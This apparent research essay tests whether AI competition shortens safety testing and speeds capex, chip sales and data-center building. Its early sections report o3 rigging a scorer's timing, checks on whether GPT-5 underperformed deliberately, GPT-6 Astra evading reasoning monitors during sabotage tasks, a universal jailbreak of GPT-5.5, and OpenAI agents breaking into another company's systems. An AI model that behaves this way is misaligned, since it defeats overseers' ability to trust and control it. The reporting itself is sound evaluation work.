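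The argument works poorly for o3. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found that o3's abilities exceeded both those of other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends. METR also caught o3 tampering with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make code run faster. The model changed how the program measured time so that its code appeared very fast. A model that does this needs more careful testing than its predecessor, because its scores are harder to trust.

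### Faster tests and earlier versions

OpenAI's claim that automation saves time is plausible. METR had an AI system read through GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the system found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own work, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who spent ten minutes checking each task would need 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

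Much of this automation depends on being able to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026). Even if automation justified shorter tests in 2025, it may therefore be a poor reason for equally short ones now.

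Better access can also make up for less testing time. For o3, METR had earlier versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final version, the model's raw reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. A week of testing with that access may be more useful than three weeks without it.

Even good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A developer that allowed twice as many days for the same tests might have learned little more.

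Developers can also start testing before the model is finished. This gives outside testers more time without delaying the release, but the version they test may differ from the one customers get. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the differences were tiny.

The UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). For cases like this, the most useful figure would be the number of days between the last important change to a model and its release, which developers seldom publish.

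### The 40–60% claim

A more precise claim circulating online is that competition has shortened safety evaluations at the major AI companies by 40–60% since 2023. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, a wiki page, attributes the figure to a 2024 analysis by RAND, an American research organization, but a search found no such report. The page also says the figure corroborates its own table, but the reductions in that table are all higher, ranging from 68% to 87%.

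A single percentage for the whole industry would mean little, because it would depend on which models were compared. The periods documented above give a fall of over 90% from GPT-4o to o1-preview, but a rise of 250% from o1-preview to GPT-5. Measuring a change properly would require the same evaluator, the same kind of access and models that posed similar risks, both before and after the event. Nobody has published such a series for the release of either ChatGPT or R1.

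### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, companies with strong rivals held back a finished model and stopped a training run, so competition does not always outweigh caution.

In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because the model could carry out cyberattacks. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Transformer describes GPT-5.5 as only slightly worse than Mythos at cyberattacks. The two companies faced much the same competition and made opposite decisions, so competition alone can't explain either decision.

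Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons. Altman suggested that talk of a model too dangerous to release was "incredible marketing", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Anthropic could still use Mythos itself and provide it to the organizations it had chosen, so it gave up less than it might seem.

Holding back one model also does little to limit access to its abilities if other developers can soon match them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 9 that Wendi Whitmore, a security executive at Palo Alto Networks, expected a model with similar abilities to be widely available within weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later.

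OpenAI's pause that summer is stronger evidence, because it affected training. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused training of Astra for two weeks and kept a larger training run for a future model on hold until late August. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they didn't reliably do what their developers intended. "I think it is a good time to slow down," he said, as quoted by the blogger thezvi.

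OpenAI had good reason not to pause. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record on Epoch's index only in June, and OpenAI had hurried to improve ChatGPT the previous winter when Google threatened it. But the pause lasted only two weeks. If it delayed Astra's release by that long, it accounts for a quarter of the 56 days between GPT-5.6 and Astra. OpenAI might also have stopped for longer if it had had no rivals. The pause is good evidence that a serious enough problem can outweigh competition for a while, but it doesn't show how much testing competition prevents in months when nothing has gone visibly wrong.

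OpenAI also slowed Astra's release because the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety rules, according to The Next Web (2026). The company introduced an alignment test that could block even its own staff from using Astra. This is sensible, since a model can attack other computers before any customer has it. An analyst who counts only the days between a near-final model and its release could easily miss a test this early.

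## Capital expenditure

A company can hurry a launch or shorten its tests within weeks, but to add computing power it needs capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spend the most, and all four publish their capex every quarter. Capex is therefore much easier to track than testing time, as long as the figures measure the same thing.

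### How companies report capex

Epoch AI found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta calculate the capex figures they present to investors differently. Alphabet counts only the cash it pays for property and equipment. Microsoft adds equipment it has received but not yet paid for and the full value of new finance leases, under which a company gets servers now and pays for them over their useful life. Meta adds only what it repays on its finance leases that year.

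If a company reacts to a rival by leasing $10 billion of servers and repaying $2 billion a year for five years, its capex rises by $10 billion immediately under Microsoft's method, by $2 billion a year under Meta's, and not at all under Alphabet's. The difference matters because finance leases accounted for about $29 billion of the $118 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025, according to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review on Charles Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics.

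Some computing power never appears in capex. Microsoft rents machines from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and records the rent as an operating expense. Meta owns only 20% of a $27 billion data center project in Louisiana and will record its payments for using the data center the same way. A company that reacted to a rival entirely by renting would show no change in capex.

Capex also includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon buys warehouses and trucks, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for only 64% of its capex in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). None of the companies publishes the share of its capex that goes to AI.

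Published totals for the first quarter of 2026 therefore differ. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) puts the four companies' capex at more than $130 billion. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives $156.1 billion because it adds Oracle and counts new finance leases for every company. An analyst who compared an early figure from Goldman with a later one from Epoch would overstate growth.

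### Why revisions to guidance are a better test

Capex guidance is a company's published forecast of its capex. Companies usually give the first figure for a year in late January or early February and update it in April, July and October. A revision made after a breakthrough shows only what the company changed, whereas growth in the yearly total also includes spending it had already budgeted for.

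A revision to capital expenditure guidance covers only about three months, which leaves less time for other causes to interfere. Guidance may still change because servers become more expensive, a supplier delivers late, or the company buys another business. Guidance for the current year also misses orders that arrive after the year ends. A company that responds in March by starting a data center for next year may leave this year's forecast almost unchanged, so the first forecast for the following year matters too.

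### Lower spending in the year after ChatGPT

Total capex fell slightly in 2023, when it should have risen if ChatGPT had set off an immediate building race. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $159 billion for 2022, $154 billion for 2023 and $241 billion for 2024. The table breaks the change down by company, using Platformonomics' figures. The 2023 amounts are calculated from its 2024 amounts and growth rates.

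| Company | 2023 capex | Change from 2022 | 2024 capex | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $41 billion | +45% | $76 billion | +83% |
| Alphabet | $32 billion | About flat | $53 billion | +63% |
| Amazon | $53 billion | Down | $84 billion | +57% |
| Meta | $28 billion | −12% | $39 billion | +40% |

Of the four companies, only Microsoft raised its spending sharply in 2023, and ChatGPT threatened it the least. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and ran ChatGPT on its own computers, so it needed more machines as the number of users grew. Google, which had declared a code red, kept its capital expenditure about flat. This pattern fits a response to demand better than a response to a rival, at least in the first year.

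Google may have wanted to build faster but been unable to. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after the code red to speed up its building noticeably. Campaign India reported that in the first quarter of 2024, Alphabet's capex rose 91% from a year earlier to $12 billion, and Microsoft's rose 79% to $14 billion. A few months earlier, according to S&P Global, executives at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had all stressed that capex would keep rising.

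One would expect a delay of about a year if these companies placed new orders in early 2023. But by 2024 they had also seen GPT-4 and more than a year of customer demand for AI. Some of the increase was probably overdue. Platformonomics argues that Google had spent too little for years compared with its earlier rate of replacing equipment. In 2023, AWS cut its capex for the first time, to $24.8 billion, then more than doubled it the next year. Growth from such a low starting point exaggerates how much any one event changed the company's plans.

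### Meta's cuts

Meta is a better test because it had published a dollar range for its 2023 capital expenditure before ChatGPT came out. It then lowered the range three times.

| Date | Meta's forecast for 2023 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | $34–37 billion | |
| February 1, 2023 | $30–33 billion | Less construction that year, because of a cheaper data center design that can run both AI and other work |
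| April 2023 | $30–33 billion | Total unchanged, with more capacity for generative AI |
| July 26, 2023 | $27–30 billion | Savings, particularly on non-AI servers, and late projects and equipment deliveries |
| October 25, 2023 | $27–29 billion | No new reason |
| Outcome | $28.1 billion | |

Meta's stated reasons for changing its spending suggest that it did not respond to ChatGPT by spending less on computing, although the totals alone give that impression. In the last quarter of 2022, Meta canceled several data center projects and wrote off $1.34 billion of data center assets as it moved to a new data center design (Meta, 2023). DCD's *Meta's data center redesign due to it scrapping AI chip rollout* attributes the redesign to Meta's decision to abandon its own AI chip and buy Nvidia's processors. Those processors run hotter and have to sit closer together, so the new buildings needed liquid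 cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity.

A company's total capex can fall while its AI spending rises. For example, a hypothetical company plans to spend $36 billion, including $12 billion for AI. It then raises AI spending to $16 billion and cuts everything else from $24 billion to $14 billion. Its capex falls by 17%, to $30 billion, but its AI spending rises by a third. Meta didn't publish such a split, so the size of its own shift is unknown.

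Meta was moving toward AI hardware before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On September 15, 2022, AIwire's *Facebook Parent Company Meta to Reequip Data Centers* (2022) reported that Meta saw a need for 64-megawatt AI training clusters, eight times the typical size of a small cluster. *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023), a Reuters investigation published by Cyprus Mail, cites a company memo dated September 20 that describes a five-hour meeting in which Mark Zuckerberg and his top managers examined Meta's computing capacity for AI. Fortune's *Top Meta executive lagging behind on A.I. developments* (2023) reported that Meta had also been raising its capex by as much as $4 billion a quarter through much of 2022, largely for AI.

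Meta also had financial reasons to cut. Its revenue had fallen for three quarters in a row, it was laying off about 11,000 people, and it had lost more than $600 billion in market value over the previous year. CNN reported that Meta's shares rose nearly 20% in after-hours trading when it announced the lower forecast in February, along with a larger share buyback. An executive who wanted to compete with OpenAI that winter would have had to argue against investors who were rewarding Meta for cutting back.

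The April update is the best evidence of a reaction to ChatGPT. Meta kept its capital expenditure forecast the same but said it now included more investment in generative AI capacity. Meta seems to have shifted money within a fixed budget, but the forecast range was $3 billion wide, so it could have added the capacity without cutting other spending.

In July, Meta attributed part of the cut to its 2023 forecast to delays "rather than a reduction in overall investment plans." Delays push spending into a later year, so their effect should disappear if we add 2023 and 2024 together. Meta spent about $67 billion over those two years, the first two after ChatGPT's release. That is less than the $71 billion it would have spent at the midpoint of its old 2023 forecast in both years, though probably much more of the money went to AI.

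Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said in spring 2023 that the company's new buildings wouldn't come online "for a few years," according to DCD's *Meta spends $7.1bn on data centers, servers, and office capex in Q1*. Meta could put new processors in existing buildings sooner, but any building it started in response to ChatGPT could do little for its models before 2025 or so.

### Budgets announced around DeepSeek-R1

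By January 2025, the four companies were spending far more, and investors briefly feared that R1 had made much of the spending unnecessary. Several large budgets were announced within weeks of R1's release, so they are easy to present as responses to it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3 | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its fiscal year ending in June |
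| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 24 | Meta forecasts $60–65 billion for 2025 |
| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| February 4 | Alphabet forecasts $75 billion for 2025 |
| February 6 | Amazon indicates about $105 billion for 2025 |
| February 24 | Alibaba announces a plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years |

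Microsoft's budget can't be a response to R1, because the company announced it 17 days before the release, when its fiscal year was already half over. Meta announced its forecast four days after R1 and before the fall in share prices, but it had already said in 2024 that its capex would keep rising in 2025, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft, Google, Meta To Aggressively Raise Data Center Spending*. Zuckerberg might have added a few billion dollars at the last minute, but a company can't plan $60 billion of data centers in four days, so most of the budget must predate R1.

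Alphabet and Amazon announced their 2025 capital expenditure forecasts about two weeks after R1's release. That was enough time to revise a forecast, but hardly enough to find sites, suppliers and power for a much larger program. Both forecasts implied slower growth than in 2024. Alphabet planned to increase spending by 43%, after a 63% increase in 2024, and Amazon planned an increase of 25%, after 57%. These plans don't look like a sudden decision to speed up, though they do suggest that R1's low training cost hadn't persuaded either company to stop building.

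Alibaba had the most time to react. It develops its own models, so DeepSeek was a direct competitor at home. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason to expand, because it is a large cloud company and anyone could rent computers to run R1, which was free. Its three-year plan exceeded its spending on the same things over the previous ten years, so its spending was clearly speeding up. Without an earlier three-year budget for comparison, there is no way to tell how much R1 added to the plan.

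Microsoft's behavior that winter fits a race least well. In late January, after R1 came out, it told investors that its capex would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting in July. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft had begun slowing construction and giving up leases in late 2024, while it renegotiated its partnership with OpenAI, and it reversed the forecast of slower growth a quarter later. The slowdown began before R1, though someone who noticed the abandoned leases only afterward might conclude that DeepSeek had convinced Microsoft it needed fewer chips.

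### How far 2025 spending exceeded the forecasts

The companies later spent much more than they had forecast. The table leaves out Microsoft, whose forecast at the time covered its fiscal year ending in June rather than calendar 2025.

| Company | First forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Difference from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $105 billion | $134.7 billion | +28% |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91.5 billion | +22% |
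| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | +16% |

Together they exceeded their forecasts by 23%, or $56 billion. The forecasts reflected little or no reaction to R1, so R1 might explain the extra spending.

However, forecasts like these are often wrong by similar amounts. Meta first forecast $30–35 billion for 2024, a year that ended before R1 was released, and spent $39.2 billion, 21% above the midpoint. Its 2025 forecast was closer, but Meta made it three months later in the planning cycle. As late as October 2024, Amazon forecast $75 billion for the year, and it then spent $83.9 billion. Compared with these misses, Meta's 2025 differences aren't unusual, and those for Amazon and Alphabet are only somewhat large.

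The pattern across companies is also evidence against the idea that R1 caused the extra spending. DeepSeek gave its model away, which threatened Meta's position as the best-known developer of open models. If fear of DeepSeek had caused the extra spending, Meta should have exceeded its forecast by the most. Instead, Meta exceeded its forecast by the least, and Amazon, which earns much of its AI revenue by renting computers to others, exceeded its forecast by the most.

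Meta and Alphabet gave reasons other than fear of a rival for raising their capital expenditure forecasts in 2025. In April, Meta raised its range to $64–72 billion and cited more data centers for AI and higher hardware costs. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast to $85 billion and cited demand from cloud customers. These statements don't rule out fear of a rival, since companies would be unlikely to admit it to investors, but the size and timing of the increases can be explained without it.

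### Growth before and after R1

The trend in past spending offers a second check that doesn't rely on what companies chose to forecast. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Because the companies define capex differently, Epoch added up cash purchases and new finance leases from their financial filings. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of quarterly capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, and found that capex grew 72% a year (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%), or about 14.5% a quarter.

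The fit describes the boom well, but it can't measure the effect of either breakthrough. It starts after ChatGPT's release, so it includes no earlier trend for comparison. It also includes the four quarters after R1, so if capex had grown by 60% a year before R1 and by 85% afterward, a single line through both periods would hide the change.

Measuring from the second quarter of 2023 also makes the growth look faster. Meta spent $6.35 billion that quarter, down from $9.22 billion two quarters earlier, so at least for Meta, the starting point is near a low. By Vanguard's count, capex grew by an average of 38% a year between 2022 and 2025.

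Vanguard's yearly figures go back to 2020, so they allow a rough test of ChatGPT's effect on capex, which grew by 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. The table compares actual spending, in billions of dollars, with what it would have been if that growth had continued and if spending had stayed at its 2022 level. The last two columns are calculations, not forecasts made at the time.

| Year | Actual | 28% growth continues | No growth after 2022 |
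|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | 204 | 159 |
| 2024 | 241 | 261 | 159 |
| 2025 | 416 | 334 | 159 |
| Three years | 811 | About 800 | 477 |

If spending would otherwise have kept growing at 28% a year, the boom added almost nothing to the three-year total, because two weak years offset the strong one. If spending would have stayed flat, the boom added 70%. The actual effect is probably between these estimates. Amazon and others had expanded quickly during the pandemic and were already cutting back in 2022, so another three years of 28% growth seems unlikely. But Meta was already planning more AI hardware, and Nvidia's H100 was about to go on sale, so growth would probably have resumed eventually without ChatGPT.

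The same method gives a rough estimate for R1. Platformonomics reports that capex rose 62% in 2024, from $155 billion to $251 billion. Another year at that rate would have brought it to about $406 billion in 2025. The actual figure was $416 billion, 2% more. With Vanguard's lower figure for 2024, the projection is $377 billion, and spending exceeded it by 10%. Projecting Vanguard's average growth from 2020 to 2024 gives $303 billion and an apparent effect of 37%.

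The last estimate is the least convincing, because its trend includes the slow year of 2023, and the acceleration had begun well before R1. The other two rest on a single year of growth, part of which was a recovery from 2023 that couldn't have continued at the same speed. Their projections may therefore be too high and hide a real effect of R1. Even so, there is no sharp break at the start of 2025.

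Quarterly figures around the release also show no acceleration in spending. Struta (2024) put the four companies' capex at $58.9 billion in the third quarter of 2024. At the 2024 growth rate, they would have spent about $75 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The company figures in *Webscale Market Tracker, 1q25* add up to $71.8 billion, 4% less. This comparison is also a simple extrapolation, and it ignores seasonal patterns, but a large immediate reaction should have been visible.

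Companies would probably not be billed for new orders that soon, so the next quarter is a slightly better test. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) tracks 20 large operators. Their capex in the second quarter of 2025 was 72% higher than a year earlier. Over the four quarters ending that June, two of which came before R1, it was also 72% higher than in the previous four. Capex grew very fast, but not noticeably faster after R1.

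### Spending in 2026

The boom continued through the third quarter of 2026, when the four companies spent over $210 billion. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

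Fitzgerald also recorded how the companies' forecasts for the year changed. By October the forecasts totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion. The table shows the changes in billions of dollars, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Change by July | Further change by October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | +20 | None |
| Alphabet | 180 | +20 | None |
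| Meta | 125 | +12.5 | +2.5 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | Less than +35 | −5 |
| Total | Over 645 | Less than +87.5 | −2.5 |

Several of the revisions have explanations other than competition, although rival AI companies released strong models throughout these months. Alphabet added $5 billion in April because it had bought Intersect, which supplies energy to data centers, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Microsoft cut $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

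Meta raised the midpoint of its capital expenditure range by 8% in April, from $125 billion to $135 billion. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* attributes part of the increase to more expensive components. If Meta's average prices had risen by 8%, the increase would have bought no additional computing power. Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026) reported that Li also said Meta had underestimated how much computing it needed, so prices probably weren't the only cause.

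Meta's spending is harder to explain by customer demand than the other three companies' spending. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and in April Google's cloud business had over $460 billion in signed contracts it had yet to fulfill. Meta sells no cloud computing, and Zuckerberg told investors that month that it didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow. Building this much without such a plan suggests Meta is worried about falling behind. But it also uses AI to choose and target advertisements, and its revenue had risen 33% in a year, so some of the new capacity has an obvious use.

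Analysts' forecasts would have been a poor baseline for 2026. In January, Otto (2026) reported that analysts expected the four companies and Apple to spend almost $500 billion combined. The four alone now expect to spend at least $220 billion more than that. Much of the gap probably arose because the forecasts were too low, as American forecasts of Soviet missiles were, rather than because the companies reacted to rivals.

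Epoch AI's trend was much more accurate at first. In February, Epoch projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the five companies spent $156.1 billion. If their spending had kept growing at 72% a year, it would have reached about $205 billion in the third quarter. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count, which excludes Oracle, spent more than that, so spending seems to have risen somewhat above the trend by the autumn. Higher prices could explain a gap of this size, and so many models came out in 2026 that the gap can't be attributed to a single breakthrough.

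The companies also have less room to react with their own money than they did in 2023 or 2025. Over the year to September 2026, the four had $62 billion left after paying for their operations and capex, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their businesses brought in. If they wanted to raise their budgets sharply in response to another rival, they would probably have to borrow or make cuts elsewhere.

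Much of their future spending is also already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in commitments for future purchases, according to Fitzgerald, more than four times its expected capex for the year. These commitments run over several years and include energy and other supplies as well as equipment. A rival's breakthrough this winter could lead Alphabet to sign more contracts, but existing contracts would already cover much of its 2027 spending.

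## Chip orders and data-center construction

Chip sales and construction records are a better guide than capital expenditure to how much a company can train, because the computing power a billion dollars buys depends on which chips are for sale and whether a building has enough electricity to run them. These records change slowly, so an analyst has to work out when a reaction to a rival's breakthrough could first appear in them before looking for one.

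### How long each step takes

An H100 begins as part of a silicon wafer, on which a factory builds up circuits layer by layer. In a step called advanced packaging, a plant then mounts the finished processor next to stacks of very fast memory. The table gives rough times for this and the later steps.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging a chip | Several months | Varies with the chip and the factory's queue |
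| Delivery of an H100 machine | 4 to 7 months | Nvidia's estimate in September 2022, before the rush for H100s |
| Installation | Up to 3 months | CoreWeave in May 2025; weeks by late that year |
| New data center | "A few years" | Meta's chief financial officer in spring 2023 |
| Grid connection | Often years for a large site | Depends on how much spare power is nearby |

A company can wait for chips, a building and power at the same time, but it can't install the chips until it has all three. So the earliest date is

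working capacity = decision + longest of (chip delivery, building, power) + installation

The next table applies this to a company that decided to expand on the day of each release. The quick cases assume that installation takes one month and a new building takes two years. The slow cases assume three months and three years.

| Situation | After ChatGPT | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Powered building ready, quick delivery | End of April 2023 | June 2025 |
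| Powered building ready, slow delivery | End of September 2023 | November 2025 |
| New building, quick | End of December 2024 | February 2027 |
| New building, slow | End of February 2026 | April 2028 |

The later dates are more realistic for ChatGPT, because buyers waited longer for H100s once demand rose. For R1, the table implies that a company that responded by starting an ordinary data center from scratch would still be building it at the end of 2026. A count of the data centers that opened in 2025 and 2026 mostly measures decisions made before R1.

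### How xAI built Colossus in four months

Some companies build much faster than this. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s on September 2, 2024. xAI says the work took about four months. It moved into an empty factory instead of putting up a building, and it ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for full grid power.

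If a company had started building on the day ChatGPT came out and worked as fast as xAI did on Colossus, it would have finished around the beginning of April 2023. But it couldn't have bought enough H100s to fill the building, because Nvidia had sold only about 95,000 worldwide by the end of that March, by Epoch AI's estimates. In the second quarter of 2024, while xAI was building Colossus, Nvidia sold about 650,000 H100s and H200s (a later version with more memory), so xAI needed only about 15% of one quarter's sales. xAI's speed depended on Nvidia having spent the previous year learning to make these chips in large numbers.

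xAI then doubled the site to 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 17, 2025, four weeks after R1. A before-and-after comparison would count the second 100,000 as new capacity in the month after DeepSeek's breakthrough, though xAI must have ordered most of those chips in 2024.

Epoch's table now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. xAI built the site to compete with companies like Anthropic, but its chips now add to Anthropic's capacity.

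### Why more orders may not mean more chips

When the factories are already working at their limit, extra orders make the queue longer. Suppose a supplier can make 100,000 chips a quarter and has 200,000 on order. A new customer waits

waiting time = unfilled orders ÷ output = 200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2 quarters

Suppose a supplier makes 100,000 chips a quarter and has unfilled orders for 200,000, so buyers wait two quarters. A rival breakthrough then frightens them into ordering another 200,000. The wait doubles to four quarters, but the supplier still makes 100,000 chips a quarter. Measuring orders would show a large reaction even though deliveries had not changed.

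The extra orders can still change who gets the chips. If five companies order the same amount and the supplier divides its output in proportion, each gets 20%. If one of them doubles its order, its share rises to 33% and each of the others falls to 17%. The alarmed company has reallocated money and gained computing power, but its rivals have lost just as much. (They may all double their orders to protect their shares, in which case the queue gets longer and nobody gains anything.)

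How long this lasts depends on how quickly suppliers can expand. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the chip industry was ready for ChatGPT because it already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and a semiconductor factory can easily switch to a new design. That is a good argument about the processors, because even at the end of 2023 Nvidia was selling AI chips at a rate of fewer than two million a year. Those chips needed only a small part of the industry's capacity, though each one is much larger than a typical gaming chip.

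The argument is weaker for packaging and memory. Most gaming chips need neither the same packaging nor the same stacked memory, so there was much less spare capacity to convert. In August 2023, almost nine months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia told investors that it had developed and approved additional capacity and suppliers for key steps such as packaging, and that it expected supply to rise every quarter through the next year, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). A sustained rise in demand did lead to more supply, but gradually.

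In December 2026, the Taiwanese research company DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 sales by 500,000 chips, partly because of new US export controls. It expected no effect on 2026 sales. In UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！*, a Taiwanese news report, analyst Weng Shu-ting explained that demand exceeded supply by so much that Nvidia could send chips meant for barred customers to other buyers. If losing some customers doesn't reduce the number of chips sold, a sudden increase in demand from the remaining customers won't raise it either.

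Large buyers can avoid the queue by reserving factory capacity in advance. Another DIGITIMES analyst said that Google orders enough chips to lock up Taiwanese manufacturing and packaging capacity through its suppliers Broadcom and MediaTek, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have had more trouble with their own chips. Deliveries can then jump suddenly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips (TPUs) rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The shipments' total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Google would normally have had to reserve the capacity well before that spring, so a rival's model released then probably didn't cause the jump.

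### Computing capacity after ChatGPT

The strongest sign of a response to ChatGPT is the amount of computing power that chip companies sold in 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023. The doubling time therefore rose from less than five months to about nine.

Epoch says the 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was "led by Nvidia's new H100 GPU." The new chip is a confounder because one H100 counts as about three of its predecessor, the A100. Capacity would have grown quickly even if Nvidia had sold the same number of chips as before.

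Epoch's estimates for each type of chip make it possible to separate the two effects. The table gives totals for Nvidia's AI chips, including the versions for China.

| Quarter | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | 0.32 |
| Q3 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | 0.44 |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | 0.60 |
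| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | 0.77 |
| Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | 0.96 |

Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, capacity grew by a factor of 5.8, because the number of chips grew by a factor of 2.7 and the average chip became 2.2 times as powerful. Measured in logarithms, the new chip explains a little less than half of the growth.

But Nvidia sold unusually few chips in late 2022, while it was switching to the H100. The second quarter of 2022, when A100 sales peaked in Epoch's data, is a fairer starting point. From then until the end of 2023, the number of chips sold only doubled.

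How much capacity the H100 would have added without ChatGPT depends on whether customers would have kept buying the same number of chips or kept spending the same amount of money. If they had kept buying 226,000 chips a quarter and all of them had been H100s, they would have added 226,000 H100-equivalents a quarter by the end of 2023. If they had kept spending $2.7 billion a quarter, they would have added only about 109,000, because Epoch puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 and an A100 at $12,000. Actual sales were 450,000 H100-equivalents, two to four times what the new chip alone would account for.

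This is good evidence that demand rose sharply in 2023, by more than a better chip can easily explain. But ChatGPT may not have caused all of the rise. A better chip gives customers a reason to spend more, since some work that was too slow or expensive on A100s becomes worthwhile. Meta was already planning larger AI clusters in September 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, too soon after ChatGPT to separate their effects using quarterly sales.

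The growth trend before ChatGPT is also hard to judge. Nvidia's sales in H100-equivalents rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, so later growth looks like a sharp break. But some customers were probably waiting for the H100, and a few quarters at the end of one chip's life don't show the normal trend.

Google's TPUs provide a useful check because their supply did not depend on Nvidia's H100. By Epoch's estimates, new TPU capacity grew 3.4 times between the first and last quarters of 2023, while Nvidia's grew 4.9 times. Google was introducing a new chip, the TPU v5e, but the number of TPUs still grew 2.4 times. Google's total capital expenditure was about flat that year, so it was apparently shifting money toward AI chips. That fits a reaction to ChatGPT, although Google may have planned the v5e's production before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

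The timing also fits. Nvidia's biggest jump came in the second quarter of 2023, when new capacity more than doubled in three months. That was four to seven months after ChatGPT's release, about as long as Nvidia had said an H100 machine would take to arrive. But new chips tend to reach large volumes a few quarters after launch, so the H100 might have produced a smaller jump at about the same time even without ChatGPT.

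Epoch's earlier trend for chip sales doesn't show the break in growth because it fits one line to every quarter from 2022 onward. That line gives growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.1, but sales did not grow at that rate in 2023 or in the years since. The figures also count chips when they are sold, and most chips sold in late 2023 would not have been in use until 2024.

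### Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers

Nvidia doesn't make its own chips, so it has to order processors, memory and packaging from other companies long before it can sell the finished products. It discloses how much it has committed to buy in its accounts, and these commitments should rise before deliveries do. The table compares them with the revenue of Nvidia's data center business, in billions of dollars.

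| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Already prepaid to suppliers | Data center revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2023 | 7.27 | 3.40 | 4.3 |
| July 30, 2023 | 11.15 | 3.81 | 10.3 |
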